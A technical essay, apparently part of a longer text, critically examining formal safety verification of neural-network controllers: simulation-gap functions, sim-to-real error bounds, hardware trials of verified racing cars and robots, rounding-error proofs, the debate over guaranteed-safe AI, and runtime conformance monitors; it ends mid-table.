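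The original monitor was working correctly, because the simulator's transitions lay outside the model. The weaker check keeps the safeguard running but no longer tests the assumption needed to apply the proof to the simulator. Prebet and colleagues write that the safeguards "provably" avoid the crashes. This is true in the model, but the evidence for the simulator is 1,000 runs in each setting. The Euler crashes show that even immediate braking, the fallback the proof relies on, can fail in the simulator.

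### Deciding whether the model or the simulator is wrong

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty throughout the study. They acknowledge that this will not always be justified, and ask whether they should have built an entirely different model instead of changing the network's actions. They could appeal to the written specification here, but note that other projects may not have one.

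The answer depends on where the policy will run. For someone who wants to use the supplied networks in the supplied simulator, the model is wrong, regardless of the specification. The retrained networks do not help that person, because the proof still does not cover the original ones.

A model of the supplied simulator would need the reference speed as an additional state variable. It would also reveal a problem with the design. If the network's inputs do not include the reference speed, they don't determine whether "brake" will slow the car or speed it up. For example, from a speed of 10 and a reference of 20, it takes three consecutive "brake" commands to bring the reference below 10.

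### Simulation-gap functions

Instead of changing the simulator to match the model, one can enlarge the model until it contains the simulator. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, do this with a simulation-gap function γ. Let f(x, u) be the next state according to a simple nominal model, and f̂(x, u) the next state in a detailed, deterministic simulator. For every state x, every input u and each state variable i, the gap function must satisfy

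> |f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u).

The environment model f(x, u) ± γ(x, u) then allows every step of the simulator, which is one-step conformance.

The method starts with a finite set of sample states, chosen so that every state in the region lies within ε of a sample. For each sample and each possible input, the researchers run the nominal model and the simulator for one step and record the difference. They then fit a function g that is as small as possible but at least as large as the difference at every sample.

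The samples alone show nothing about the states between them. The earlier discussion of complete test suites ended with the need for a limit on how quickly the residual can change, and the method relies on such a limit. A function has continuity constant L, usually called a Lipschitz constant, if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two points. Let d(x) be the absolute difference between simulator and model for a fixed input, L₁ its continuity constant, and L₂ that of g. For any state x, let r be a sample within ε of x. Then

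> d(x) ≤ d(r) + L₁ε ≤ g(r) + L₁ε ≤ g(x) + L₂ε + L₁ε.

The first and last inequalities follow from the continuity constants, and the middle one holds because g is at least as large as the difference at each sample. The gap function is therefore γ(x) = g(x) + (L₁ + L₂)ε.

Halving ε halves the added margin but multiplies the number of samples by about 2ⁿ for n state variables. For a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, Sangeerth and colleagues report ε = 0.0087 over a space of 10 by 10 in position and a full turn in orientation. By volume alone, covering this space takes at least 228 million balls of radius ε. With 441 inputs, that means about 100 billion simulated steps. The whole calculation reportedly took 7.3 hours, which would require almost four million steps per second. Unless the researchers reused samples between positions where the robot behaves identically, it is doubtful that the samples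 covered the space as densely as the theorem requires.

### How the continuity constant is obtained

The bound is only as reliable as L₁, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from a finite number of samples because the simulator's transition function is unknown. The slope between two sampled points can never exceed the true constant but may be far below it. Statistical methods can extrapolate from the observed slopes, but the result is still an estimate. The researchers claim "100% correctness guarantees", which is true only if their estimate is at least as large as the true constant.

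The robot in the earlier example moves exactly as commanded except on a slippery strip between 7.8 and 7.85 m. Samples 10 cm apart can miss the strip, for example by falling at 7.78 and 7.88 m. Every measured difference is then zero, so the estimated constant and the gap function are also zero, but the true difference on the strip is 0.2 m. No finite constant is correct here, because the difference jumps at the edge of the strip. Simulators can produce similar jumps when objects touch or when a script switches behaviour.

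A tester who can read the simulator's code may be able to derive a valid constant from its equations. Otherwise, the finished gap function is worth checking on fresh random states, because the earlier bound of about 3/n for n clean tests does not depend on the constant.

### Results for the Mecanum robot and the pendulum

The original method requires the user to choose the form of g, and a poor choice gives a loose bound. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for g instead. They also allow continuous inputs, so the samples have to cover the inputs as well, to within a distance εᵤ. With εₓ for the states, the margin becomes

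> A√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + Lₓεₓ + Lᵤεᵤ,

where A is the continuity constant of the network, and Lₓ and Lᵤ are those of the difference between simulator and model. A constraint during training limits A, but the researchers again estimate Lₓ and Lᵤ from samples.

The researchers tested the method on a Mecanum robot, whose wheels let it move in any direction. The robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In the Gazebo simulator, a controller designed only for the nominal model drove the robot into an obstacle. After they added the gap function to the model and designed a new controller, the robot reached the target. Collecting the data and fitting the network took about a day and a half.

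Judging from the reported numbers, the network seems to have made the bound worse. The largest fitted values of g were 0.11 and 0.08 for the two position coordinates. The network's Lipschitz constant was 10, with εₓ = 0.01 and εᵤ = 0.014, so its slope alone adds 0.17 to the margin. The estimated Lipschitz constants for the difference are about 1 and add only 0.02. The gap is therefore at least 0.19 everywhere, although the nominal robot moves by at most 0.3 per step in each direction. If no sampled difference exceeds 0.11, replacing the network with a constant would tighten the bound to about 0.13 for all states and inputs by the same continuity argument, because a constant has no slope to allow for.

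In the pendulum experiment, the controller had to keep the angle between 0 and 0.2 rad. A controller designed with the gap function did so in the PyBullet simulator, but one designed without it did not. Sangeerth and Jagtap do not give the gap values for this experiment, but the 2024 paper gives puzzling values for a similar one. The nominal angle changes by at most 0.0025 rad per step, since the time step is 0.005 s and the highest permitted velocity is 0.5 rad/s. Yet the gap function allows an additional error of about 0.0075 rad per step. If this error always pushes the angle down, the angle falls by at least 0.005 rad per step whatever torque the controller applies, and leaves the range within 40 steps.

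With the gap function as printed, no controller can guarantee that the enlarged pendulum model stays in the range, although the paper reports one that does. The printed function matches a sample distance of 0.0056 instead of the stated 0.0022. Correcting for this still leaves an error of about 0.0035 rad, which is more than the controller can compensate for, so the reported controller presumably came from a smaller gap function. The simulated pendulum did stay within the range, but the published numbers do not show that it always will.

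### When the simulator is random

The method also assumes that the simulator always produces the same next state from the same state and input. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the Turtlebot controller designed with the 2024 gap function 1,000 times from the same starting state in Gazebo. It collided in 44 of the runs, which they attribute to randomness in the simulator.

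Their new gap function bounds the distance between the next state predicted by the nominal model and the average next state in the simulator. They estimate this average by repeating the step 1,000 times for each sample and input. A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs, but a bound on the average does not meet premise 2. If a robot commanded to move 2 m moves 1.8 m half the time and 2.2 m the other half, its average move matches the nominal model even though every move differs from it by 0.2 m. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the expected trajectory, and they leave individual trajectories to future work.

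The proof also has a gap. It bounds the probability of a large sampling error for one state and input at a time, but the theorem requires the errors to be small at all the samples simultaneously. With millions of samples, the chance that at least one error is large can be much higher than for a single sample.

### From the simulator to the real system

Let G(x, u) be the set of successors that the simulator can produce, and F(x, u) the set that the real system can produce. A proof in the environment model E carries over to the real system through the simulator if, wherever premise 2 applies,

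> F(x, u) ⊆ G(x, u) ⊆ E(x, u).

Comparing the model with the simulator tests only the inclusion G ⊆ E, which by itself establishes nothing about the real system. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, but the real system's behaviors can be close to the simulator's without being included among them, and no real machine will match a deterministic simulator exactly.

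The remedy is to measure the error between the simulator and the real system and include it in the model. If every real successor is within δ of the simulated one, and every simulated successor is within γ of the nominal one, then by the triangle inequality every real successor is within γ + δ of the nominal one. The model must therefore allow f(x, u) ± (γ + δ), and the solver must repeat the proof with this larger set.

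Suppose the model of the robot on the track allows an error of 0.1 m, the simulator stays within 0.06 m of the commanded movement, and the real robot stays within 0.05 m of the simulator. The model covers the simulator's behavior, but the real robot could deviate from the commanded movement by up to 0.11 m, so these bounds don't show that the proof applies to the real robot.

The sum can be pessimistic because the two errors may point in opposite directions. If a direct comparison shows that the real robot always stays within 0.09 m of the commanded movement, the original model is wide enough and the argument does not need the simulator. A simulator is useful when it captures complicated behaviour that the nominal model lacks. The remaining difference between simulator and hardware may then vary slowly from state to state, so fewer hardware tests are enough to bound it. But this is also an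 assumption about continuity that needs justification.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the one-step error between a simple motion model and the hardware. They draw N independent pairs of a state and a command, take the largest error they observe, and let the model deviate by up to that amount at every step. The guarantee is the same as the earlier one for a single fitted number. With 299 samples, the enlarged model contains a new step with probability at least 99%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers single steps drawn in the same way as the samples, so the bound for a whole run again weakens as the run gets longer.

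The measured error must also cover everything the policy receives as input. The neural networks for a small racing car in *Case Study* (2019) had passed verification, but the physical car crashed because of faulty readings from its LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. An error bound measured only on the car's position and speed would not have included those readings.

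## Testing the model against the deployed system

A solver returns the same "safe" result whether a robot's position sensor works or has come loose, so only measurements on the deployed system can show whether the result applies to it.

### What each fault breaks

The K-step query requires xᵢ₊₁ ∈ E(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)). On hardware, this line makes two claims:

The condition uᵢ = π(xᵢ) means that the motors receive the command that the policy in the query would choose in the true state, and xᵢ₊₁ ∈ E(xᵢ, uᵢ) means that the model allows the result of that command.

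Premise 2 covers only the claim about results. The induction proof took the claim about commands for granted, because it assumed that the real robot applies π to its true state.

A one-step test can therefore miss a dangerous fault. Suppose the robot on the track has motors that behave exactly as modelled and a position sensor that reads 5 cm too low. At 7.90 m the sensor reads 7.85 m, so the policy commands another 2 m. With the permitted disturbance of 0.1 m, the robot reaches the wall at 10 m. If a tester measures the true positions with a tape, the residual of this step is 0.1 m, which the model allows. The tester can find the fault by comparing the sensor's readings with the tape measurements. Comparing commands is less effective because the wrong reading changes the command only when the robot is between 7.85 and 7.90 m.

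| Fault | Constraint it breaks | Example on the track | Measurement that shows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor fault | uᵢ = π(xᵢ) | The sensor reads 5 cm too low | Readings against surveyed positions, on the surfaces and in the light of the real site |
| State-estimation error | uᵢ = π(xᵢ) | An estimate based on wheel turns loses 2 cm per move and is 6 cm too low after three | Estimates against an external tracker, over runs of full length |
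| Delay | uᵢ = π(xᵢ) | Each decision uses the position one step earlier, so a robot that starts at 2 m goes to 4, 6, 8 and 10 m | Time stamps at the sensor, the policy and the motors, all from one clock |
| Finite precision | uᵢ = π(xᵢ) | The controller stores the threshold 7.85 as 7.9 | Outputs of the deployed code against those of the verified network, for the same inputs |
| Actuator error | xᵢ₊₁ ∈ E(xᵢ, uᵢ) | The robot moves 10% too far | Commanded distance against distance travelled |
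| Unmodelled agent | The unsafe set x ≥ 10 | Someone leaves a crate at 9.5 m | A camera that records everything on the track |

The query can allow for most of these faults once someone has measured them. A bounded sensor error becomes output noise, and a delay becomes an extra state variable that stores the previous position. Unmodelled agents are harder to handle because nobody has a complete list of what might appear on the track.

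### A racing car that did not detect the walls

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues trained twelve neural networks to steer a small racing car, the F1/10, through hallways. They verified ten of the networks and then tested all twelve on the real car. The networks receive only LiDAR distances and choose a steering angle ten times a second. The constant throttle gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

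The environment model contains equations for the car's position, speed and heading. It also contains an observation model, which calculates the length of each laser ray from the car's state and the known positions of the walls. The property to be proved is that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 cm wide, stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. That is enough time for it to take a right-angled corner and get about halfway down the next hallway.

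The observation model made verification slow. When the heading is slightly uncertain, a ray can hit more than one wall, and the verifier has to follow every possibility. Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided the starting range into 40 or 100 pieces and ran the verification tool Verisig on each. For the slowest network, each piece took 6.4 hours on average. The network itself accounted for 5% to 20% of the computing time, and the models of the car and its sensor took the rest.

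All twelve networks that drove the car use 21 rays, whereas a full scan has 1,081. One network with 41 rays passed on 98 of its 100 pieces, and the other two pieces had not finished after 24 hours. Verification did not finish for a second 41-ray network or for either of the two 61-ray networks. The paper's introduction says that Verisig could handle layers of 128 neurons and around 40 rays, but no network it verified had both.

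The real hallways had the same dimensions as the modelled ones. The networks were trained with either DDPG or its successor, TD3. Each network drove ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallways.

| Networks | Crashes with reflective surfaces covered | Crashes in the unmodified hallways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified, trained with DDPG (4) | 5 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
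| Verified, trained with TD3 (6) | 5 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Not verified, trained with DDPG (2) | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All (12) | 11 of 120 | 48 of 120 |

The verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered. According to the proof, the car should never crash or even come within 0.3 m of a wall, but the experimenters counted a run as safe if the car did not touch a wall.

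Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults. A laser ray that hits a reflective surface may not return to the sensor, and the reading then looks as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The network may receive the maximum range of 5 m for a wall 1 m away. The observation model excludes such a reading. As printed, its formulas contain no error term, so they also exclude a reading that is wrong by 1 cm.

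The researchers tested the observation model on the hardware by keeping the car still at a known position. More than 90% of the rays were within 5 cm of the prediction, but this comparison left out the reflected rays, which later caused crashes.

The researchers conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when no reflections occur. The crash counts do not really test this, because the two unverified networks crashed in 1 of 20 runs in the covered hallways, a slightly lower rate than that of the verified networks. In the unmodified hallways, one verified network crashed in all ten of its runs, while one unverified network crashed in two.

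The difficulty of verifying a network may predict its crashes better than the verification result does. Three of the verified networks passed only after the researchers split the starting range into smaller pieces, which suggests that these networks react strongly to small changes in their inputs. They crashed in 18 of 30 runs in the unmodified hallways, while the other seven crashed in 18 of 70. However, six of those seven were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

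The faults were easy to reproduce in simulation. With five rays missing at random near the corner, the simulated car showed a similar pattern to the real one:

| Verified network | Safe runs in simulation with missing rays | Safe runs in the unmodified hallways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
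| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

If the environment model had allowed five missing rays, the proof would therefore have failed for all four networks, as it should. A new proof would need a network that tolerates missing rays, which the researchers could not train with the algorithms they used. The proof would also require much more computation, because there are 20,349 possible combinations of five missing rays out of 21 at every step.

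### A mobile robot with a verified safety module

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the policy into two networks. A large model interprets the task and condenses it into a short list of numbers. A small network, the only one that needs verification, takes this list and 11 LiDAR distances as input. It has two layers of 32 neurons and chooses whether the robot turns left, turns right or drives forward.

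The safety rules forbid certain actions based on measured distances. For example, if the three leftmost rays measure at most 0.2 m, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. The verifier looks for inputs on which the small network obeys every rule, whatever numbers the large model sends. For the network used on the physical robot, the verifier certified 77.1% of the input space. On the remaining inputs, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule. The certificate is statistical, with 97.6% confidence that the network breaks a rule on at most 0.5% of the certified volume.

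A Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled indoor robot, drove 18 episodes in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. It had no collisions with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% without it, which corresponds to 5 of 18 episodes. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the shield.

By the bound for clean test series, 18 independent episodes without a collision still allow a collision rate of

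> 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%

at 95% confidence. Getting the bound down to 1% would take 299 clean episodes. The comparison with the unshielded robot is more informative. If both versions drove 18 episodes and the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded half only about 2% of the time. So the trial is fairly good evidence that the shield helps, but it says little about how rare collisions are with it.

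The verified rules also cover less than a trajectory-level proof would. Each rule concerns a single decision, and the query doesn't model what happens next. Whether obeying the rules prevents collisions depends on the robot's surroundings. The 11 rays are 18° apart, so at 0.2 m the gaps between them are about 6 cm, wide enough for a thin table leg. Read literally, the rule about the three leftmost rays applies only when all three are short, which at that distance requires an obstacle about 12 cm wide.

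Corsi and colleagues write that the guarantees carry over to the robot "as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated", but calibration in the usual sense is not enough, because the robot's software sets any ray without a valid reading to the maximum range of 3 m. The same kind of error made the racing cars crash. In front of a glass door, a perfectly calibrated LiDAR could report free space, and neither the small network nor the shield would react.

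The software averages neighbouring beams and the last three to five scans, which removes brief dropouts but does not help with a surface that never reflects the laser back. A cautiously designed shield would treat a missing reading as an obstacle, though this would cause some unnecessary stops. Averaging five scans at ten scans per second also delays the distance reading by 0.2 s. If the real robot drives as fast as the simulated one, 0.25 m/s, it is 5 cm closer to an obstacle ahead than the average indicates, so the 0.2 m threshold takes effect at 0.15 m.

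### Measuring the gap and repeating the verification

Engineers can also update the model with measurements from hardware before relying on the policy. Akella and colleagues applied their sampling method to a four-legged robot and to the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. A simple model describes both kinds of robot by their position and heading.

On the Robotarium, the largest error in 600 samples was 0.198. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of further samples drawn in the same way stay below it. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a bound that holds for at least 97% of further samples at the same confidence. The researchers then simulated controllers in the widened models until they found one for each robot that succeeded in at least 99% of runs, at 95% confidence. Without further tuning, these controllers succeeded on the hardware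 in all 40 Robotarium runs and all 10 runs with the four-legged robot. With so few runs, the true failure rates could still be as high as 7% and 26%, respectively.

The widened Robotarium model would be of little use in a solver query. Its time step is 0.033 s and the robot's top speed is 0.2 m/s, so the robot moves less than 7 mm per step. An error of 0.198 must therefore come mostly from the heading or the position measurement. But the model combines metres and radians in a single number, so it also allows the disturbance to move the robot 0.198 m per step, about 30 times as far as the robot can drive. A worst-case solver would quickly find a collision for any controller.

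Akella and colleagues avoided this problem because they tested the controllers with randomly drawn disturbances, which largely cancel out over many steps. Real errors, such as a constant 10% overshoot, may not cancel out. Measuring separate bounds for position and heading would be better for a K-step query.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the model's equations. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) uses reachset conformance to fit six models to recordings of a six-joint robot arm. The arm's computer sends a command every 4 ms, and the researchers assume that the data connection delays commands and measurements by one cycle each. The simplest model contains only the equations of motion. Adding the delay to it made the fitted reachable sets 8 to 15 times smaller, depending on the joint. Adding both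 the delay and an observer, which estimates the joint's velocity from its measured position, made them 10 to 16 times smaller.

All six models contain the recordings, so a conformance check alone would not have revealed that the simplest one was missing a delay. The omission shows up only as much larger uncertainty sets, which may cause a proof that depends on the model to fail.

Liu and colleagues also propose a loop for designing the model and the controller together:

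1. Fit the model to the available test data and design a controller for it.
2. Run the controller on the robot and record new data.
3. Stop if the model contains the new data. Otherwise, add them and return to step 1.

The loop was introduced because models that left out relevant dynamics often led to controllers that would have made the real arm unstable. Reachset conformance does not transfer stability from the model to the real arm, and the earlier tests had not excited the missing dynamics. Deliberately testing unstable behaviour could damage the arm or injure its operator, so step 2 needs its own precautions.

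The same loop suits a learned policy, because each retrained version may visit states that earlier recordings do not cover. But the bound on violations must account for the number of rounds, just as it must when there are several candidate models.

### Rounding errors and imperfect brakes

For rounding errors, a proof can replace the measurement, because the designers know exactly how the processor calculates. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) combines such a proof with proofs that the system stays safe indefinitely.

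They begin with a robot at distance p from a wall that chooses a forward speed v and keeps it for T seconds. In exact arithmetic, the rule Tv ≤ p keeps the robot safe forever. But once it has reached the wall, the only permitted speed is exactly 0, and the slightest error pushes it through the wall. Stopping earlier only postpones the problem, because the robot cannot back away and the errors add up. The track robot's proof fails at the fifth step for the same reason. If the robot may also reverse, it can correct the errors, and a slightly stricter rule keeps it safe.

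Teuber and colleagues express this as a game. The controller chooses an action that the rules permit, and an opponent then changes the sensor reading or the action by up to a fixed amount. The rules are robust if the controller always has an action that stays safe whatever the opponent does. If they are not robust, no network can pass verification against them, so it makes sense to check the rules first and then check whether the network always chooses a safe action.

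One set of rules that failed came from the adaptive cruise control proof by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer. The proof guarantees safety as long as braking at exactly full strength would avoid a crash, so the guarantee can fail if the brake delivers slightly less. The researchers revised the rules, proved them safe again and verified the network for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Verifying the network took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without the errors.

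They then used the tool Daisy to produce code for the network that calculates with a fixed number of digits and whose rounding error is guaranteed to be at most 1.0. The bound in the proof is also 1.0, but it covers the combined error of computation and actuator, so this leaves no room for error in the brakes. If measurements on a car showed a brake error of up to 0.3, the rounding error would have to stay below 0.7. The brake error has to be measured in tests on the car because it cannot be derived from the proof.

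When a network chooses between separate actions, even a tiny error near a decision boundary can turn "brake" into "accelerate", so one can't show that the action stays approximately the same. The verifier must instead show that wherever an error could change the decision, the other action is safe too. Teuber and colleagues proved this for another cruise control network and for two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions.

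### The dispute over world models

An engineer can test a model of a hallway or a brake by measuring the real one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a verifier prove that much more capable AI systems, working in open environments, meet a safety specification under an explicit mathematical model of the world. Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build good enough models for the threats that matter most.

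Dickson uses the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars to show what proofs achieve today. The rover's engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

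Two of Dickson's further objections correspond to the premises of the inclusion result. Premise 2 requires a model that allows everything the world can do. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body over several years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Premise 1 requires the model's start set to contain the real starting state, and he notes that a map of just one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. He concludes that guarantees will at best apply to rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

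A safety proof doesn't need this much precision. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues allows any braking up to a limit instead of predicting what the driver in front will do. But this works only because engineers can find a realistic limit that is tight enough for a proof. No such limit is known for the effect of an arbitrary DNA sequence on the human body. A model certain to include the true effect would have to allow harm from almost every sequence, so the verifier could certify almost nothing. Dickson's conclusion therefore holds for this property.

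In a comment published with Dickson's post, a reader objects that the post attacks a stronger claim than its opponents make. The opponents' examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make the pathogens on a list, and AI chips that provably work only within a permitted area. These properties are much easier to model. For the synthesiser, the model has to cover what the machine produces for a given order, and engineers can test this output. The guarantee is also narrower, because a dangerous sequence that is not on the list would pass.

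Other defenders of formal methods accept most of Dickson's points but draw a different conclusion. They expect much more powerful adversaries, which would make strong guarantees more valuable, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Dickson expects advances in AI to come too late to make a decisive difference. Better AI could speed up the proofs and suggest better models, but someone would still have to compare those models with the world. Adversaries make that comparison harder because they can look for cases that random tests rarely include.

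Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a position between the two in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

The robot trial by Corsi and colleagues fits the more modest version of the proposal. They verify rules about distances a sensor can measure. They acknowledge that this excludes rules that require the robot to recognise what it is holding, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

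## Monitoring conformance during operation

Tests before deployment check only a sample of the transitions that premise 2 covers, so some untested transitions may violate the model. A runtime monitor checks each transition that occurs during operation by comparing the measured successor state with the set of states the model allows. It raises an alarm if the measured state lies outside that set.

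Checking each transition is enough for a single run because the induction proof applies premise 2 only to that run's transitions. Suppose the run began in the query's start set, the verified policy chose every action, and every transition so far has passed the check. Then the run has visited only states that the solver has shown to be safe, even if the model is wrong about transitions that this run never made. However, the monitor can check a transition only after it has happened.

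### From a proved model to an arithmetic formula

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors from models that a theorem prover has verified. Its main example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f to a value between −1 and (m − x)/ε, and the level then changes at the rate f. The prover shows that this tank never overflows.

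The derivation starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. This is false for many combinations of values, so it has no general proof. But the prover can simplify the statement until only arithmetic remains:

> −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

A plus marks a new value, and t⁺ is the time since the last decision. During operation, a program only has to insert the measured numbers.

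For the robot, the same simplification removes the unmeasured disturbance w and leaves |x⁺ − x − u| ≤ 0.1, which is the residual check used on the recorded traces.

In the water tank formula, the equation for x⁺ allows no error, so a real tank would trigger an alarm in almost every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected noise and disturbance to the model before the proof. The formula may also be stricter than the model, because it only has to imply that a suitable run of the model exists. So an alarm means that the guarantee no longer holds, but the model may still allow the transition.

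### Judging the action and judging the response

The first condition in the water tank formula concerns only the controller's choice. A program called the controller monitor can check this condition before the valves move and replace a forbidden flow with a safe one. The model monitor checks the whole formula at the start of the next cycle, when the new water level is known.

A simulation of a tank with a 2 s cycle and a maximum level of 1 shows why both the controller monitor and the model monitor are necessary. At 4 s the controller requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the request with a command to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 s an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second raised the level 0.1 above the prediction. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was correct. The model monitor raised an alarm at 14 s, and the tank stayed safe because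 the disturbance was small.

An older safeguard called Simplex switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one when necessary. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), one difference between ModelPlex and Simplex is that ModelPlex checks the whole model.

With a K-step query, the policy is already part of the proof, so the controller monitor only has to confirm that the motors receive the command π(x). When the proof covers a set of control rules instead, engineers can verify in advance that the network always satisfies them. Prebet and colleagues point out that a network verified this way can run without a controller monitor. The model monitor is still necessary, because no analysis of the network can establish how the environment will respond.

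The monitor's software could also contain errors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the verified model down to the executable program, which they tested on robot hardware. The proofs do not cover whether the physical model is faithful, which the monitors check during operation.

While both monitors pass, every measured state is safe, and the next one will be safe too if the next transition conforms. This can continue indefinitely if the proof rests on an invariant, but a four-step proof guarantees nothing after the fourth step, even if every check has passed. The monitors also check only the quantities in the formula, and only at the times of measurement. A crate on the track would not change the residuals, so it needs a separate check.

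### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose the robot always moves 10% too far and starts at 1.24 m. Its first step has a residual of 0.2 m, so the monitor raises an alarm at 3.44 m and the robot stops far from the wall. In a second run, the robot starts at 1.84 m and moves exactly as commanded until it reaches the slippery strip.

| Step | Constant slip: position (m) | Residual (m) | Slip only at the fourth step: position (m) | Residual (m) |
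| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.24 | – | 1.84 | – |
| 1 | 3.44, alarm and stop | 0.2 | 3.84 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0 | 5.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 0 | 7.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0 | 10.04, alarm and collision | 0.2 |

In the second run the monitor works perfectly and prevents nothing. To be useful, it needs a safety margin that absorbs the first faulty step. Let D be the most by which any real step can overshoot its command, including steps that the model excludes. Let H be the furthest the robot can still travel after that step before the fallback has brought it to rest. The robot may carry out a command u at position x only if

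> x + u + D + H < 10.

With D = 0.2 m and a brake that holds immediately (H = 0), the robot may drive 2 m only from positions below 7.8 m. The original policy drives from positions up to 7.85 m, so it needs either a lower threshold or an extra check before each command. Mitsch and Platzer call such a check a prediction monitor. It determines whether any deviation within a stated bound could make the system unsafe before the next decision. From 7.84 m the robot could reach 10.04 m, so the monitor would reject the command and the robot would stop at 7.84 m.

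The value of D has to come from tests or physical knowledge. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate arbitrarily far from the model. The monitor therefore still requires an assumption, but a weaker one. A single step may break the model's bound, as long as it stays within D and the fallback then works.

This is less restrictive than assuming the larger error at every step. A five-step proof with |w| ≤ 0.2 throughout requires a threshold below 7.6 m, but with the monitor, a threshold below 7.7 m is enough. The robot then stops below 9.8 m in normal operation, and one faulty step of 0.2 m still leaves it short of the wall. The larger error can't accumulate, because the brake holds the robot after the first alarm.

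A slow monitor makes H larger. If the alarm arrives one step late, the policy has already issued another command, and H has to include the distance this adds. The robot with constant slip would then stop at 5.64 m instead of 3.44 m, which is harmless in this case.

The fallback also has to work in conditions that the model failed to describe. If the wheels are slipping, a brake that relies on them may slip too. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback can recover from a violation of the model, but only if it takes over at the start of the faulty transition and the system then behaves as modelled. A real monitor detects the violation only at the end of that transition. The fallback therefore needs its own proof and tests, from the states that a faulty transition can reach and on the surfaces where faults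 are likely.

### Noisy sensors and gradual drift

If the position sensor can be wrong by 5 cm, the monitor no longer has the true states. It can only check whether some pair of true positions within 5 cm of the two readings would satisfy the model. This raises the robot's limit on the measured residual from 0.1 to 0.2 m, so the robot that moves 10% too far passes if its readings are accurate.

Mitsch and Platzer show that small discrepancies can accumulate under such a pairwise check. If the sensor error is at most Δ, the true value can drift by up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction over n steps without an alarm. For the robot's sensor, that is 0.4 m over three steps. In their example, a monitor tracks another aircraft's speed, which is modeled as constant. The pairwise monitor accepted two drifting measurements and raised an alarm only at the next one, when the reading changed by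 more than 2Δ in one step.

Their remedy is to keep a running estimate of the possible true values. Here is how it works for the robot with constant slip, assuming that the readings happen to be exact:

1. The first reading is 1.24 m, so the true position is between 1.19 and 1.29 m.
2. After a command of 2 m, the model allows positions from 3.09 to 3.39 m. The reading of 3.44 m allows 3.39 to 3.49 m. Only 3.39 m fits both.
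3. After another 2 m, the model allows 5.29 to 5.49 m, but the reading of 5.64 m allows 5.59 to 5.69 m. No position fits, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The running estimate detects the slip at the second step, more than 4 m from the wall. It performs the same check as the solver does on a whole trace, but stores only one interval. With several state variables, the exact set of possible states can become complicated, and a check that uses a simpler enclosing set will miss some violations.

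Both methods assume that the sensor's error stays within its bound. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which compares several instruments, to handle faulty sensors. The policy must also be safe for every true position consistent with the reading, which requires a separate proof.

In simulations with perfect sensors, their monitors classified every step correctly, even with disturbed actuators. With random sensor errors the results were worse:

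| Simulated system | Passed steps that really conformed | Conforming steps that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
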